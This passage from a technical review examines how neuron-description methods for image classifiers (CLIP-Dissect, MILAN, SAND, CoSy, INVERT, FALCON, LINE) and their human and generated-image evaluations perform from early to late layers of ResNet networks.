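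In a separate test that left out neurons the raters considered uninterpretable, layer1 scored 3.77 and layer4 scored 3.78. The raters were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that early layers score lower partly because of neurons without a clear theme. More recent ratings are unlikely to settle this, because the crowdsourced comparison in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) covers only a few models and layers, mainly later ones.

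Other vague captions are probably fair imitations of what annotators wrote. Hernandez and colleagues describe many of the human descriptions as "accurate, but generic". For example, people wrote "text" for a conv3 neuron in AlexNet that responds specifically to text on screens. For neuron 27 in conv1 of ResNet-152, a person wrote "blue areas in pictures" and MILAN produced "blue lines". For neuron 13 in layer1 of ResNet-50, MILAN produced "nothing", while the other methods produced "darkness" and "black". MILAN's caption may be a fair imitation too, since someone looking at black patches might well write "nothing".

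The task encouraged this sort of answer because workers had to summarise everything in the regions and saw no images that failed to activate the neuron. Without such images, it is hard to know whether "blue areas" is too broad. This probably matters more for early neurons, because a small patch of blue could be an example of a colour, an edge or a texture, while a highlighted dog's face leaves fewer possibilities.

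There is less evidence that people lacked a short phrase. If they had, descriptions would probably be longer in early layers, as people tried to explain in a sentence what they could not name. But descriptions for the ImageNet version of ResNet-152 averaged 4.7 words in conv1 and 4.6 in layer4, and in the corresponding AlexNet the average was slightly lower in conv1 than in conv5. This isn't conclusive, since workers paid 8 cents had little reason to write more, and someone who couldn't find the words may just have written "patterns".

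Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, used a better test. They showed people example images from a group that a network had formed, then asked which of two new images belonged to it. They then repeated the task with a short description in place of the examples. Even for the groups that corresponded least well to ImageNet's categories, people who saw examples chose correctly 72% of the time for one network and 90% for another, where guessing would give 50%. The network had grouped whole images, rather than images that activate a single early neuron, but the same test would work for neurons. If people succeeded with the examples but failed with even the best available description, the problem would be the wording. If they failed with both, better wording would probably not help.

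## Human ratings of CLIP-Dissect labels from the first layer to the last

MILAN learned from human descriptions of neurons, and many of those descriptions were vague. CLIP-Dissect doesn't need them. Like Network Dissection, it picks a label from a list, but its list has 20,000 words, and nobody has to outline objects in the probing images. When Oikarinen and Weng asked people to rate the labels in five layers of two networks, the first layer's labels scored highest in both. This is hard to reconcile with a steady decline towards the input. But the raters judged whether a word fitted ten pictures, and a word can fit them without naming what the neuron detects.

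### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

The method has three steps:

1. CLIP converts each probing image and each word into a vector (a list of numbers). The program computes the inner product of every image vector with every word vector, which measures their similarity. The results form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study and records the mean of the neuron's activation map for each image.
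3. It compares this list of means with every column of the matrix. The word whose column matches best becomes the neuron's label.

The larger of the two rating studies used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and the images in Broden as probing images, so the matrix had about 110,000 rows and more than two billion entries.

The third step depends heavily on how the program measures a match. With cosine similarity, which compares the two lists across all the images, CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for only 16% of ResNet-50's output-layer neurons, compared with the 95% mentioned earlier. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron.

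The 95% comes from SoftWPMI, a softened version of the score that MILAN uses:

score(word) = Σ log(1 + w · (p − 1)) − log P(word)

The sum runs over the probing images. For each image, p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word out of the whole vocabulary, and w is the image's weight. The weights fall evenly from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have a weight of 0 and add log 1 = 0 to the score, so the label depends on 100 images out of about 110,000.

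Even among those 100 images, the first few have the most influence on the score. CLIP divides its probability among 20,000 words, so the average word gets 0.00005 per image. At such low values, a small increase in p raises the score about 15 times as much for the top image as for the hundredth, and the top ten images account for about a third of the total effect.

P(word) measures how well the word fits the top images of all the neurons in the layer, on average. Subtracting its logarithm acts as a penalty, like the second term in MILAN's score, but MILAN applies only a fifth of it. CLIP-Dissect applies the full penalty, which may help a specific word such as "snorkeling" beat a general one such as "blue".

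Oikarinen and Weng chose the SoftWPMI formula because it did best overall on the output layer, where they could check labels against the class names. Early-layer neurons have no class names to check against, so a different formula might work better for them.

### The ratings by layer

In the smaller study, two evaluators judged the labels of 50 random neurons in each of five layers. The networks were a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a scene dataset. The evaluators looked at the ten images that activated each neuron most and answered "yes" (counted as 1) if the label described most of them well, "maybe" (0.5) if it fitted about half of them or was slightly wrong or too general, and "no" (0) if it described most of them poorly.

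The larger study used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It covered 200 random neurons per layer, or every neuron in smaller layers, such as the 64 in conv1. Three people rated each label from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it described the ten images.

| | conv1 | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two evaluators (0 to 1)** | | | | | |
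| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.805 | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.410 | 0.695 |
| **Mechanical Turk (1 to 5)** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.90 | 3.48 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 3.83 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

Conv1 scored highest and layer4 second highest in all four rows, and the lowest score was always in layer2 or layer3. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, such as the 0.02 between layer1 and layer4 of ResNet-50 on Mechanical Turk. The larger study included all the neurons from the smaller one, so it isn't a fully independent confirmation.

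Raters gave even random words from the vocabulary an average score of 2.61. The labels for ResNet-50 beat that average by 1.29 points in conv1 and by 0.77 in layer3. Oikarinen and Weng tested random words on ten neurons per layer but reported only the overall average. If raters accept random words more readily for conv1's images than for other layers' images, part of conv1's lead would disappear.

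Oikarinen and Weng suggest that neurons at the two ends of the network respond to clear low-level or high-level concepts, while those in the middle are harder to describe. One word may not be enough to describe a middle-layer neuron. They tried two-word labels built from the 100 best single words for each neuron and found them promising but inconsistent and slow to compute.

Raters gave CLIP-Dissect's conv1 labels high scores, whereas in 2017 raters accepted only 37% of Network Dissection's conv1 labels. CLIP-Dissect has a much larger vocabulary, but its raters also had a different task. The 2017 raters judged highlighted patches, while CLIP-Dissect's raters judged whole images, so a word could pass because of something elsewhere in the picture.

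### "Underwater" or "blue"

CLIP-Dissect gets many low-level features right. In ResNet-152, it gave correct colour names to several conv1 neurons and identified a layer1 neuron as responding to text, which MILAN missed. But Oikarinen and Weng describe three errors in conv1 of the same network. Two are the labels mentioned earlier, "underwater" for blue and "zebra" for stripes. The third, which they consider the worst, is that CLIP-Dissect entirely missed neuron 24's response to white backgrounds.

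Their general explanation is that CLIP-Dissect discards spatial information. A conv1 neuron's activation map shows exactly where the stripes are, but CLIP-Dissect reduces the map to one number, and CLIP produces one vector for the whole picture, so nothing separates the stripes from the grass or the animal's legs. Captions of zebra photographs probably include "zebra" more often than "stripes", so "zebra" matches better. White backgrounds are even harder to label, because people writing captions seldom mention them.

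Labels that score well by CLIP-Dissect's own measure also sometimes name a correlated object instead of what the neuron detects. Among the ResNet-50 layer1 neurons that Oikarinen and Weng present as the most interpretable, CLIP-Dissect labelled four "snorkeling". MILAN described two of these as fluorescent objects in blue and green, which sounds closer to what a layer1 neuron could detect.

A person who sees ten underwater photographs has good reason to accept "underwater" or "snorkeling" as a label. Suppose a neuron responds equally to the 200 very blue photographs in a set of 1,000 and not at all to the others. The set contains only 20 underwater scenes, all among those 200, and the rater sees ten of them. The rater would give both "blue" and "underwater" the highest rating, because both describe all ten photographs. Over all 1,000 photographs, however, the correlation between the neuron's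 response and the presence of the concept is 1 for "blue" and only 0.29 for "underwater".

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier rating studies, including the one for CLIP-Dissect, for measuring only recall, the share of strongly activating pictures that fit the label. Such ratings don't show whether the label also fits pictures that activate the neuron more weakly, or whether other pictures of the same thing activate it.

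This probably inflates the ratings for conv1 more than those for layer4. A conv1 neuron's response is averaged over the whole photograph, so its top images tend to be ones that the feature fills almost completely. Ten photographs that are blue from edge to edge have an obvious theme, and several words would fit them. Fewer words fit a layer4 neuron that responds to one kind of dog, and a rater can see that "cat" is wrong.

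### What the top images leave out

Top images are also a poorer guide to what an early neuron does for the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the response of one ResNet-50 neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error) changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.32% of the total change in conv1 and 2.0% in layer4. Their share would be 0.2% if every photograph mattered equally. The half of the photographs that activated a neuron least accounted for 45% of the change in conv1 and 15% in layer4.

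A label could still hold for those weaker responses. In the original CLIP-Dissect paper, Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations for some of the most interpretable neurons. Most labels fitted the top 0.1% well and the rest poorly, but labels for colours and other low-level concepts fitted the lower ranges better than most. They note that the poor fit is partly because a collection of photographs contains few examples of any one object. If only 50 of 50,000 photographs show coffee mugs, even a perfect mug detector will have no mugs below its top 0.1%. So although raters see too few pictures to verify a colour label, some colour labels would probably still fit if raters also saw images with weaker responses.

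The 2024 paper also tests labels automatically across the neuron's whole range of responses. SigLIP, a newer model related to CLIP, estimates the probability that each of 10,000 new pictures contains the label's concept. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's real responses. Oikarinen and Weng used the same test for their linear explanations, which describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The scores below are for the version whose concepts were chosen with another SigLIP model.

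| Average correlation | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Linear explanations | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| **ResNet-18, Places365** | | | | |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Linear explanations | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

CLIP-Dissect's labels for layer1 and layer4 of ResNet-50 got nearly the same ratings on Mechanical Turk, but in the SigLIP simulation the labels for layer1 score only about a third as high as those for layer4. Oikarinen and Weng think this is partly because early neurons are harder to describe and partly because SigLIP judges whole pictures and cannot simulate what happens at each position. Another problem is that a label like "blue" indicates only whether the colour is present, while an early neuron's average response depends on how much of it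 there is.

Linear explanations narrow the gap, with layer1 scoring about 60% as high as layer4 in both networks. They use an average of 3.3 concepts per neuron in layer1 of ResNet-50, and the program fits them to all responses instead of the top 100. Some of the weakness of early labels therefore comes from the form of the label and the choice of images. The gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used related SigLIP models to choose the concepts and to score them. When they scored layer4 of ResNet-50 with CLIP instead, linear explanations dropped from 0.38 to 0.30, and CLIP-Dissect only from 0.19 to 0.17. They did not report scores for conv1, so this test cannot directly contradict its first place in the human ratings.

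### Hiding the rest of the picture

If the loss of location information causes the errors in early layers, restoring it should help. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) uses the neuron's activation map to mask the parts of each picture that did not activate it. CLIP then matches only the visible regions with words. For a stripe neuron, the mask would hide the grass and anything else around the zebra, which should make "stripes" more likely to be chosen as the label.

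The researchers tested the labels with generated pictures, as Kopf and colleagues had done for CLIP-Dissect. They counted how many pictures generated from a label activated the neuron strongly enough to rank in its top 0.1%. This tests cause better than asking whether a word fits the neuron's existing top images, because a neuron that detects blue may not respond to every generated picture of snorkeling.

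| Share of generated pictures in the top 0.1% | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 18% | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 15% | 14% | 10% | 23% |
| SAND | 24% | 16% | 15% | 38% |

SAND did better than CLIP-Dissect in every layer of ResNet-50. The share rose by about half in layer1 and by two thirds in layer4, though the margins of error are wide enough that the layer1 improvement could be partly chance. If missing location were mainly an early-layer problem, layer1 should have gained the most. SAND also has a vocabulary of more than 190,000 concepts, including phrases of up to four words, so the masks may not account for all of the improvement.

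Labels for early-layer neurons were somewhat more sensitive to the mask's shape. When Srinivas and colleagues changed the setting that determines this shape, 76 to 78% of the layer1 neurons in a small test kept exactly the same label, compared with 86 to 88% in layer4. Most of the new labels were close in meaning to the old ones.

Masking doesn't remove correlated features that occur in the same place. For neuron 191 in layer1, the label described something the top images had in common but not what made the neuron respond, and the generated pictures showed the mistake. Srinivas and colleagues also describe a "checkerboard" neuron in layer2 and a "spirals" neuron in layer3, whose activation maps differ from the visual cues people might use to recognise those patterns. Even when a label sounds right, the neuron may respond to a different part of the pattern than a person would point to.

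### Asking raters about more than the top images

The crowdsourcing study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues appeared in its final form in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*. Its raters do not judge whether a label suits a neuron. They see 15 pictures at a time, drawn from the whole range of responses, and select those that contain the concept. The researchers then compute the correlation:

ρ = mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

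Here a is the neuron's activation on a picture, and c is the probability, estimated from the raters' answers, that the picture contains the concept. The bars stand for averages and the σs for standard deviations. A neuron that responds to blue but is labeled "underwater" would score lower because it also responds to blue pictures taken on land.

In the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that having three people check every picture for a single label would cost about $600. They therefore chose mostly pictures with both a strong neuron response and a high SigLIP estimate for the concept, and corrected the calculation for this choice. They also had to allow for mistakes, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time on concepts with known answers.

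Correlations were low even in late layers, with the best method averaging about 0.2. For 100 neurons in layer4 of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.14 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.18 for linear explanations limited to one concept. Ratings of top images therefore seem to make layer4 labels, like conv1 labels, look better than they are.

The study tested only layer4 and a late layer of a vision transformer, so how much each layer benefits is still unclear. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods might change in lower layers, where Broden's labels are more suitable and methods based on Network Dissection might do better. The SAND study's results on generated pictures fit this suggestion, with Network Dissection slightly ahead of CLIP-Dissect in layer1 and behind it in the other three layers, but the layer1 lead of about two percentage points is well within the margin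 of error.

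## Testing descriptions with generated images in CoSy

Ratings and correlations both depend on a person or a model judging whether a picture shows a concept. In CoSy (short for Concept Synthesis), Kopf and colleagues avoid that step by generating the pictures from the description itself, so they know in advance what each one should show. They also make the most direct claim that descriptions get worse towards the input. Their conference slides list as a new insight that "explanation methods struggle to explain lower layer neurons".

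A low CoSy score can have causes other than a bad description, and some of them probably affect early neurons more than late ones.

### From a description to a score

Kopf and colleagues insert a description such as "coffee mug" into the prompt template "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" and generate 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. They run these pictures and a set of control photographs through the network and average the neuron's activation map for each image. For networks trained on ImageNet, the controls are the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

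Two formulas compare the responses to *n* control photographs, each written *a*, with the responses to *m* generated pictures, each written *b*.

AUC = Σ 1[a < b] / (n · m)

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s

The sum in the first formula runs over every pair of a control photograph and a generated picture. The term 1[a < b] is 1 if the generated picture gets the stronger response and 0 otherwise. In the second formula, the bars stand for averages and s is the standard deviation of the control responses.

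If four control photographs produce responses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two generated pictures produce 3.5 and 5, there are eight pairs of one generated picture and one control. The response of 3.5 is higher than three of the controls and the response of 5 is higher than all four, so the AUC is 7/8 = 0.875. The average response is 4.25 for the generated pictures and 2.5 for the controls, a difference of 1.75. The standard deviation of the control responses is 1.29, so the MAD is 1.75/1.29 ≈ 1.36.

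If the stronger response were 50 instead of 5, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the MAD would be almost 19. AUC depends only on the ranking, so one extreme response cannot distort it. Unlike MAD, however, AUC has an upper limit. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that AUC often gets so close to this limit, which is 1, that it no longer separates good descriptions from better ones.

The test needs no human raters. On three graphics processors, generating the pictures for three descriptions takes about 12 minutes.

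### Checks on neurons with known names

Kopf and colleagues chose the template by comparing five candidates on 50 ImageNet classes. They used CLIP to measure how closely the generated pictures resembled real photographs of the same class. With SDXL, the average similarity was 0.72 for the close-up template, 0.71 for "photo of", and 0.64 for "a painting of". For classes of scenes, "photo of" did slightly better than the close-up template, so they used it for networks trained on scenes.

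CoSy then tested whether networks respond differently to generated and real pictures of the same thing. In four networks, it compared how 50 output-layer neurons responded to generated and real pictures of their own classes. The generated pictures produced slightly stronger responses, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes.

The most important check compared correct descriptions with random ones. For ResNet18's output-layer neurons, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46. Randomly chosen class names had an AUC of 0.47 and a MAD of −0.11, about what chance would produce. The other three networks had AUCs of 0.99 for true names and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. Changing the image generator's random seed made little difference, and the AUC averaged 0.998 across ten seeds and six classes.

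CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct object name from a random one, but random class names are easy to reject. Every correct description in these checks named an object class. Kopf and colleagues did not run the same check with "blue" or "vertical stripes" on a neuron known to detect them.

### INVERT and FALCON

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, another method tested in the CoSy experiments. INVERT needs labeled pictures but, unlike Network Dissection, doesn't need outlines. For each label, it computes the probability that a random picture with the label activates the neuron more than a random picture without it. This probability is the AUC again, computed on real photographs, and the label with the highest AUC becomes the description.

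For ImageNet, the list contains the 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. INVERT can join labels with AND, OR and NOT, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to single labels. On ResNet18's output layer, INVERT found the correct class for 73.2% of the neurons, compared with 19.2% for Network Dissection.

INVERT also reports a p-value for each label, to show that the match is not a coincidence. But a program that picks the best of 1,000 labels can easily reach a low p-value by chance. Even if a neuron's responses were pure noise, the best match among 1,000 classes of 50 photographs each would be expected to reach an AUC of about 0.63, with a p-value near 0.001. Testing the label on new pictures, as CoSy does, is a good safeguard because a lucky match in the first set would not recur in the second.

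INVERT's labels depend heavily on what the dataset contains. Bykov and colleagues found that INVERT labelled neuron 154, in the average-pooling layer of ResNet18, "African chameleon". After they added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the dataset, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. Adding labelled pictures of colours and edges might similarly correct some early-layer labels, but in the CoSy experiments INVERT had only the labels that came with the dataset.

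*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, which takes its words from LAION-400m, a very large collection of captioned pictures. FALCON crops a neuron's top-activating images to the regions that matter most for the response, uses CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop, and scores the words in them. It then looks for pictures that resemble the top-activating ones in most respects but barely activate the neuron, and discards any word that also fits those pictures.

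One neuron's top-activating images showed Komondors, a breed of shaggy white dog. "White" scored highest and "dog" second highest, but FALCON discarded both because they also fit pictures that activated the neuron weakly. It kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Discarding such words is sensible for a neuron that detects one breed of dog, but it could be harmful for an early neuron that responds to how much white a picture contains. Pictures with a little white would activate that neuron weakly, which might cause FALCON to discard "white", the correct word.

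FALCON normally describes a neuron only if more than ten images activate it strongly and the CLIP similarity is above 0.8. In ResNet18, only 7 of the 128 neurons in layer2, 5 of the 256 in layer3 and 15 of the 512 in layer4 met these conditions. Kopf and colleagues needed 50 neurons per layer, so they set both thresholds to zero. Most of FALCON's scores in their main experiment are therefore for neurons that the original method would not have described.

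### Scores in the second-to-last layer

Kopf and colleagues first compared three methods in the layer just before the output, using 50 random neurons per network. The table shows the results for the convolutional networks.

| | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC** | | | |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
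| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| **MAD** | | | |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT matches or slightly outperforms CLIP-Dissect by AUC and does slightly worse by MAD. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so the measure may favour it. MILAN performs close to chance, and its descriptions for ResNet50 trained on ImageNet do worse than chance.

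MILAN's scores are low even in a late layer, so a near-chance score in layer1 is not evidence of a problem specific to early layers. Kopf and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to abstract descriptions such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. MILAN may also have described these neurons badly, since human raters gave its captions for ResNet-50 low marks too.

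### Scores from layer1 to the output layer

The layer experiment used ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with 50 random neurons from each of layer1 to layer4 and the output layer, but none from conv1. The researchers tested MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and FALCON, although FALCON worked only on layer2 to layer4. CoSy reports that scores generally rise with depth for all methods, more clearly in MAD than in AUC.

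CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored well in every layer, including layer1, while MILAN and FALCON scored poorly, with AUCs near 0.5 throughout. The evidence for an early-layer gap therefore comes mainly from the drop in MAD for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. Given these results, "struggle" is a strong word for how the methods perform in early layers.

Kopf and colleagues repeated the comparison on the few neurons that met FALCON's original thresholds. FALCON still scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, and scores were again lower in layers closer to the input, but 5 to 15 neurons per layer are too few to establish a trend. FALCON's poor results are surprising because, in a study of 115 neurons and groups of neurons by Kalibhat and colleagues, raters chose its words as the best description 86% of the time and MILAN's 13%. Those raters saw cropped pictures that activated the neuron strongly and others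 that activated it weakly, but they did not test whether new pictures of the described thing would activate it.

The output layer also has an advantage because INVERT's list contains the correct name of every output-layer neuron, and Kopf and colleagues added the class names to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 words. The comparison between layer1 and layer4 is fairer, but INVERT is still at a disadvantage because ImageNet's labels name things. For a neuron that detects crossed diagonal lines, the closest label may be "chainlink fence".

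### Why Kopf and colleagues think early layers score lower

Kopf and colleagues' two explanations are that language may lack words for low-level abstractions and that image generators may have trouble with prompts such as "white objects".

CoSy illustrates the problem with neurons from layer2 of ResNet18. It shows each neuron's descriptions next to a feature visualisation, an artificial image that a program has adjusted step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images suggest that the neurons detect simple patterns, but the methods generally described something more complex.

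The problem in these examples more likely lies in how the methods choose their words than in the image generator or a gap in English. SDXL can usually draw what a complex description refers to, such as a named object, so the generator doesn't explain why a neuron responds weakly to the pictures. English may also have a phrase for the pattern that the methods failed to produce. But Kopf and colleagues picked a few neurons as illustrations and did not count how often this happens.

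CoSy also tested whether general words lead to more varied pictures than specific ones. It started with "ladybug" and "pug" and moved up through the categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to "entity". It generated 50 pictures for each word, measured how similar they were to one another, and found no correlation between how general a word was and how similar its pictures were.

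The paper mentions this test when it discusses the difficulty of describing low-level features, but the test doesn't measure that difficulty. "Animal" and "entity" are general words, but they don't describe low-level features, and no chain of categories leads from "pug" to "brown" or "curved edge". If anything, the result points to a problem with the generated images. Pictures of "animal" should vary more than pictures of "pug". If they don't, 50 of them cover only a small part of what the word means, and the score of a neuron that responds to animals in general could depend on which animals SDXL generates.

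The close-up template may make this worse. Of the five templates, it produced the most uniform SDXL pictures of ImageNet classes, with an average similarity of 0.89 within a class, compared with 0.84 for "photo of".

Kopf and colleagues defend the test by arguing that a description should be understandable to people, but a description that people understand may still be hard for SDXL to draw. For example, a person with a ruler and a protractor can draw "thin parallel lines at 30 degrees" from the words alone. They also say that more specialised image models might help, which suggests that they don't attribute the low scores only to the descriptions.

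### Can SDXL draw an edge?

Kopf and colleagues checked SDXL's pictures only for classes of objects and scenes. The best template differed between these two types, so low-level features may well need their own. Given the prompt "Realistic photo of a close up of stripes", SDXL will probably add a shirt, a zebra or a wall, along with colours, shadows and outlines. A neuron that detects vertical stripes may also respond weakly if half of the pictures show horizontal ones. These are inferences from the prompt's wording, since CoSy includes no measurements of how well SDXL draws low-level features.

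In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), researchers studying single neurons in the monkey visual cortex used a text-to-image model that could not draw an edge at the angle a neuron prefers, so they rotated every generated picture through a full circle.

Generated pictures may activate hidden neurons differently from real ones, even when their content is right. For *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) listed the objects in real photographs of scenes and had SDXL generate a matching picture from each list. In the last hidden layer of their network, 42 of the 64 neurons responded less strongly on average to the generated pictures. If the type of picture made no difference, about 32 would do so by chance.

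Kopf and colleagues had found slightly stronger responses to generated pictures, but in output-layer neurons. The prompts may explain part of the difference. In a close-up of a coffee mug, the object the neuron detects fills the frame, while a generated room can contain the right furniture and still differ from the original in many ways. Sen Sarma and colleagues also compressed and blurred real photographs. Mild compression and blurring did not reproduce the full effect, so poor image quality is probably not the only cause.

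A training result also shows that generated pictures differ from real photographs in ways that affect a network. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on SDXL pictures correctly classified 83.2% of new SDXL pictures but only 30.5% of real photographs. Neither study covered early layers, where the differences could be larger or smaller. Early neurons respond to fine detail, and a generator can get that detail wrong even when the objects in the picture look convincing.

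### When the control photographs contain the feature

As the earlier example of a blue-detecting neuron showed, a feature common in the control photographs limits the AUC a correct description can get. It limits the MAD even more.

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to every picture that contains its feature and weakly to every other picture, with small random differences within each group. Suppose also that the description is correct and the generator draws the feature every time. If q is the share of control photographs that contain the feature, the AUC is 1 − q/2 and the MAD is about √((1 − q)/q).

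| Share of control photographs with the feature | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one ImageNet class) | 0.9995 | 31.6 |
| 5% | 0.975 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.0 |

Between the first row and the second, the AUC hardly changes, while the MAD falls by 86%. In ResNet18, the decline towards the input is also clearer in MAD than in AUC. Scores could therefore fall towards the input even if the descriptions were equally good in every layer.

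These values are calculated for idealized neurons. With correct labels, real output-layer neurons in ResNet18 have an average MAD of 6.46 instead of 31.6, probably because photographs of other classes also activate them to varying degrees. Early-layer neurons could score higher than the table suggests, because a generated picture can contain much more of a feature than an ordinary photograph does. Zaigrajew and colleagues later found descriptions with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer they tested, so common features in the control photographs can't be the main reason why MILAN and FALCON scored near 0.5.

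Kopf and colleagues examined one version of this problem by repeating the check with true and random class names after removing photographs of the correct class from the control set. For ResNet18, the AUC for true names stayed at 0.98 and the MAD rose slightly, from 6.46 to 6.59. But they removed only 50 of 50,000 photographs. For a neuron that detects blue, the same check would mean removing every photograph with a lot of blue in it, which could be a large part of the set.

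### Wrong labels with high scores

A single score depends on the quality of the description, the quality of the pictures and the content of the control set, so a wrong label can score higher than the right one. Suppose a neuron detects blue, and half of the control photographs contain enough blue to activate it. One method labels the neuron "blue", but because this prompt is vague, only 35 of the 50 pictures SDXL generates contain much blue. Another method labels it "snorkeling", and all 50 pictures are full of blue water.

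Each blue picture outranks a random control photograph 75% of the time, and each of the other pictures 25% of the time. The AUC for "snorkeling" is 0.75. For "blue" it is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, which is not far above chance. These numbers are invented, but CLIP-Dissect did label several neurons in layer1 of ResNet-50 "snorkeling".

High scores in early layers are therefore as hard to interpret as low ones. INVERT had a high AUC even in layer1, although its candidate labels are ImageNet's classes and categories. It may have selected classes whose photographs contain a lot of the colour or texture that the neuron detects. SDXL's pictures of those classes would probably contain a lot of it too, so the label would score well without naming that colour or texture.

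INVERT's own results show how strongly AUC favours narrow descriptions. For neuron 88 in the average-pooling layer of ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues required the description to cover increasing shares of the photographs. The AUC was 0.96 for a combination of three kinds of vehicle that covered 0.3% of them, 0.92 for a description that covered 0.7%, and 0.82 for one that covered 1.6%. A correct description of an early neuron might have to cover 20% or more of the photographs.

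Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness. They took concepts that described neurons well and removed half of each concept's labels at random, which made the description too narrow. A reliable measure should then give a lower score. The type of AUC that CoSy uses fell for only 53% of the neurons and MAD for 60%, while correlation fell for 99%. The neurons came from vision and language models, and many were output-layer neurons, so the figures for early layers could differ.

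They consider this insensitivity partly useful with generated pictures, because it keeps unlabelled examples among the control photographs from lowering every score. But they advise against relying on such a measure alone, and suggest also using real photographs and having people judge whether the label fits the ones that activate the neuron.

That combination could still let "snorkeling" pass if the raters saw only top-activating images. CoSy itself also needs to be checked in early layers, by repeating the comparison of true and random descriptions on conv1 neurons whose weights plainly show which colour or edge they detect. If the correct descriptions scored no better than random ones, the problem would be the generated images or the control set.

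## Searching for better descriptions of early layers with LINE

LINE adapts CoSy's test of finished descriptions to search for better ones. It keeps trying new descriptions and chooses the one whose pictures activate the neuron most.

LINE's search helps test the idea that image generators cannot draw low-level features. If Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) could not produce pictures that activate early neurons, LINE would fail in early layers whatever words it tried. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that it succeeds there, with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer they tested. This shows that SDXL can produce such pictures. But LINE could also reach a high score by naming an object that shows the feature, so the result doesn't prove that SDXL can draw the feature when a prompt names it.

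### How the search works

LINE handles one neuron at a time:

1. It runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and ranks the classes by the neuron's responses. The top five class names and five random ones go on a scoreboard. SDXL draws pictures of all ten, so that every score on the board comes from generated pictures.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the names and scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
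3. SDXL draws five pictures of the concept. The prompt asks for "a realistic photo" and adds a random camera angle and type of lighting.
4. The neuron's mean response to the five pictures becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, which LINE scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

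The language model receives names, scores and a list of its earlier proposals, which it may not repeat, but no pictures. For ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the search took almost nine minutes per neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues timed each stage and found that generating the pictures took 88% of the total time.

One neuron in layer4 of ResNet50 shows how the scores guide the search. The starting names included "thresher" (0.90), "wreck" (0.73) and "hartebeest" (0.69). The language model's first proposal, "harvest machine", scored 1.09, and its sixth, "gatherer", had the highest score, 1.33. The summary, "farming", scored only 0.52. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that the neuron is specific to harvesting and that pictures of farming contain too many other things.

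### Getting from objects to features

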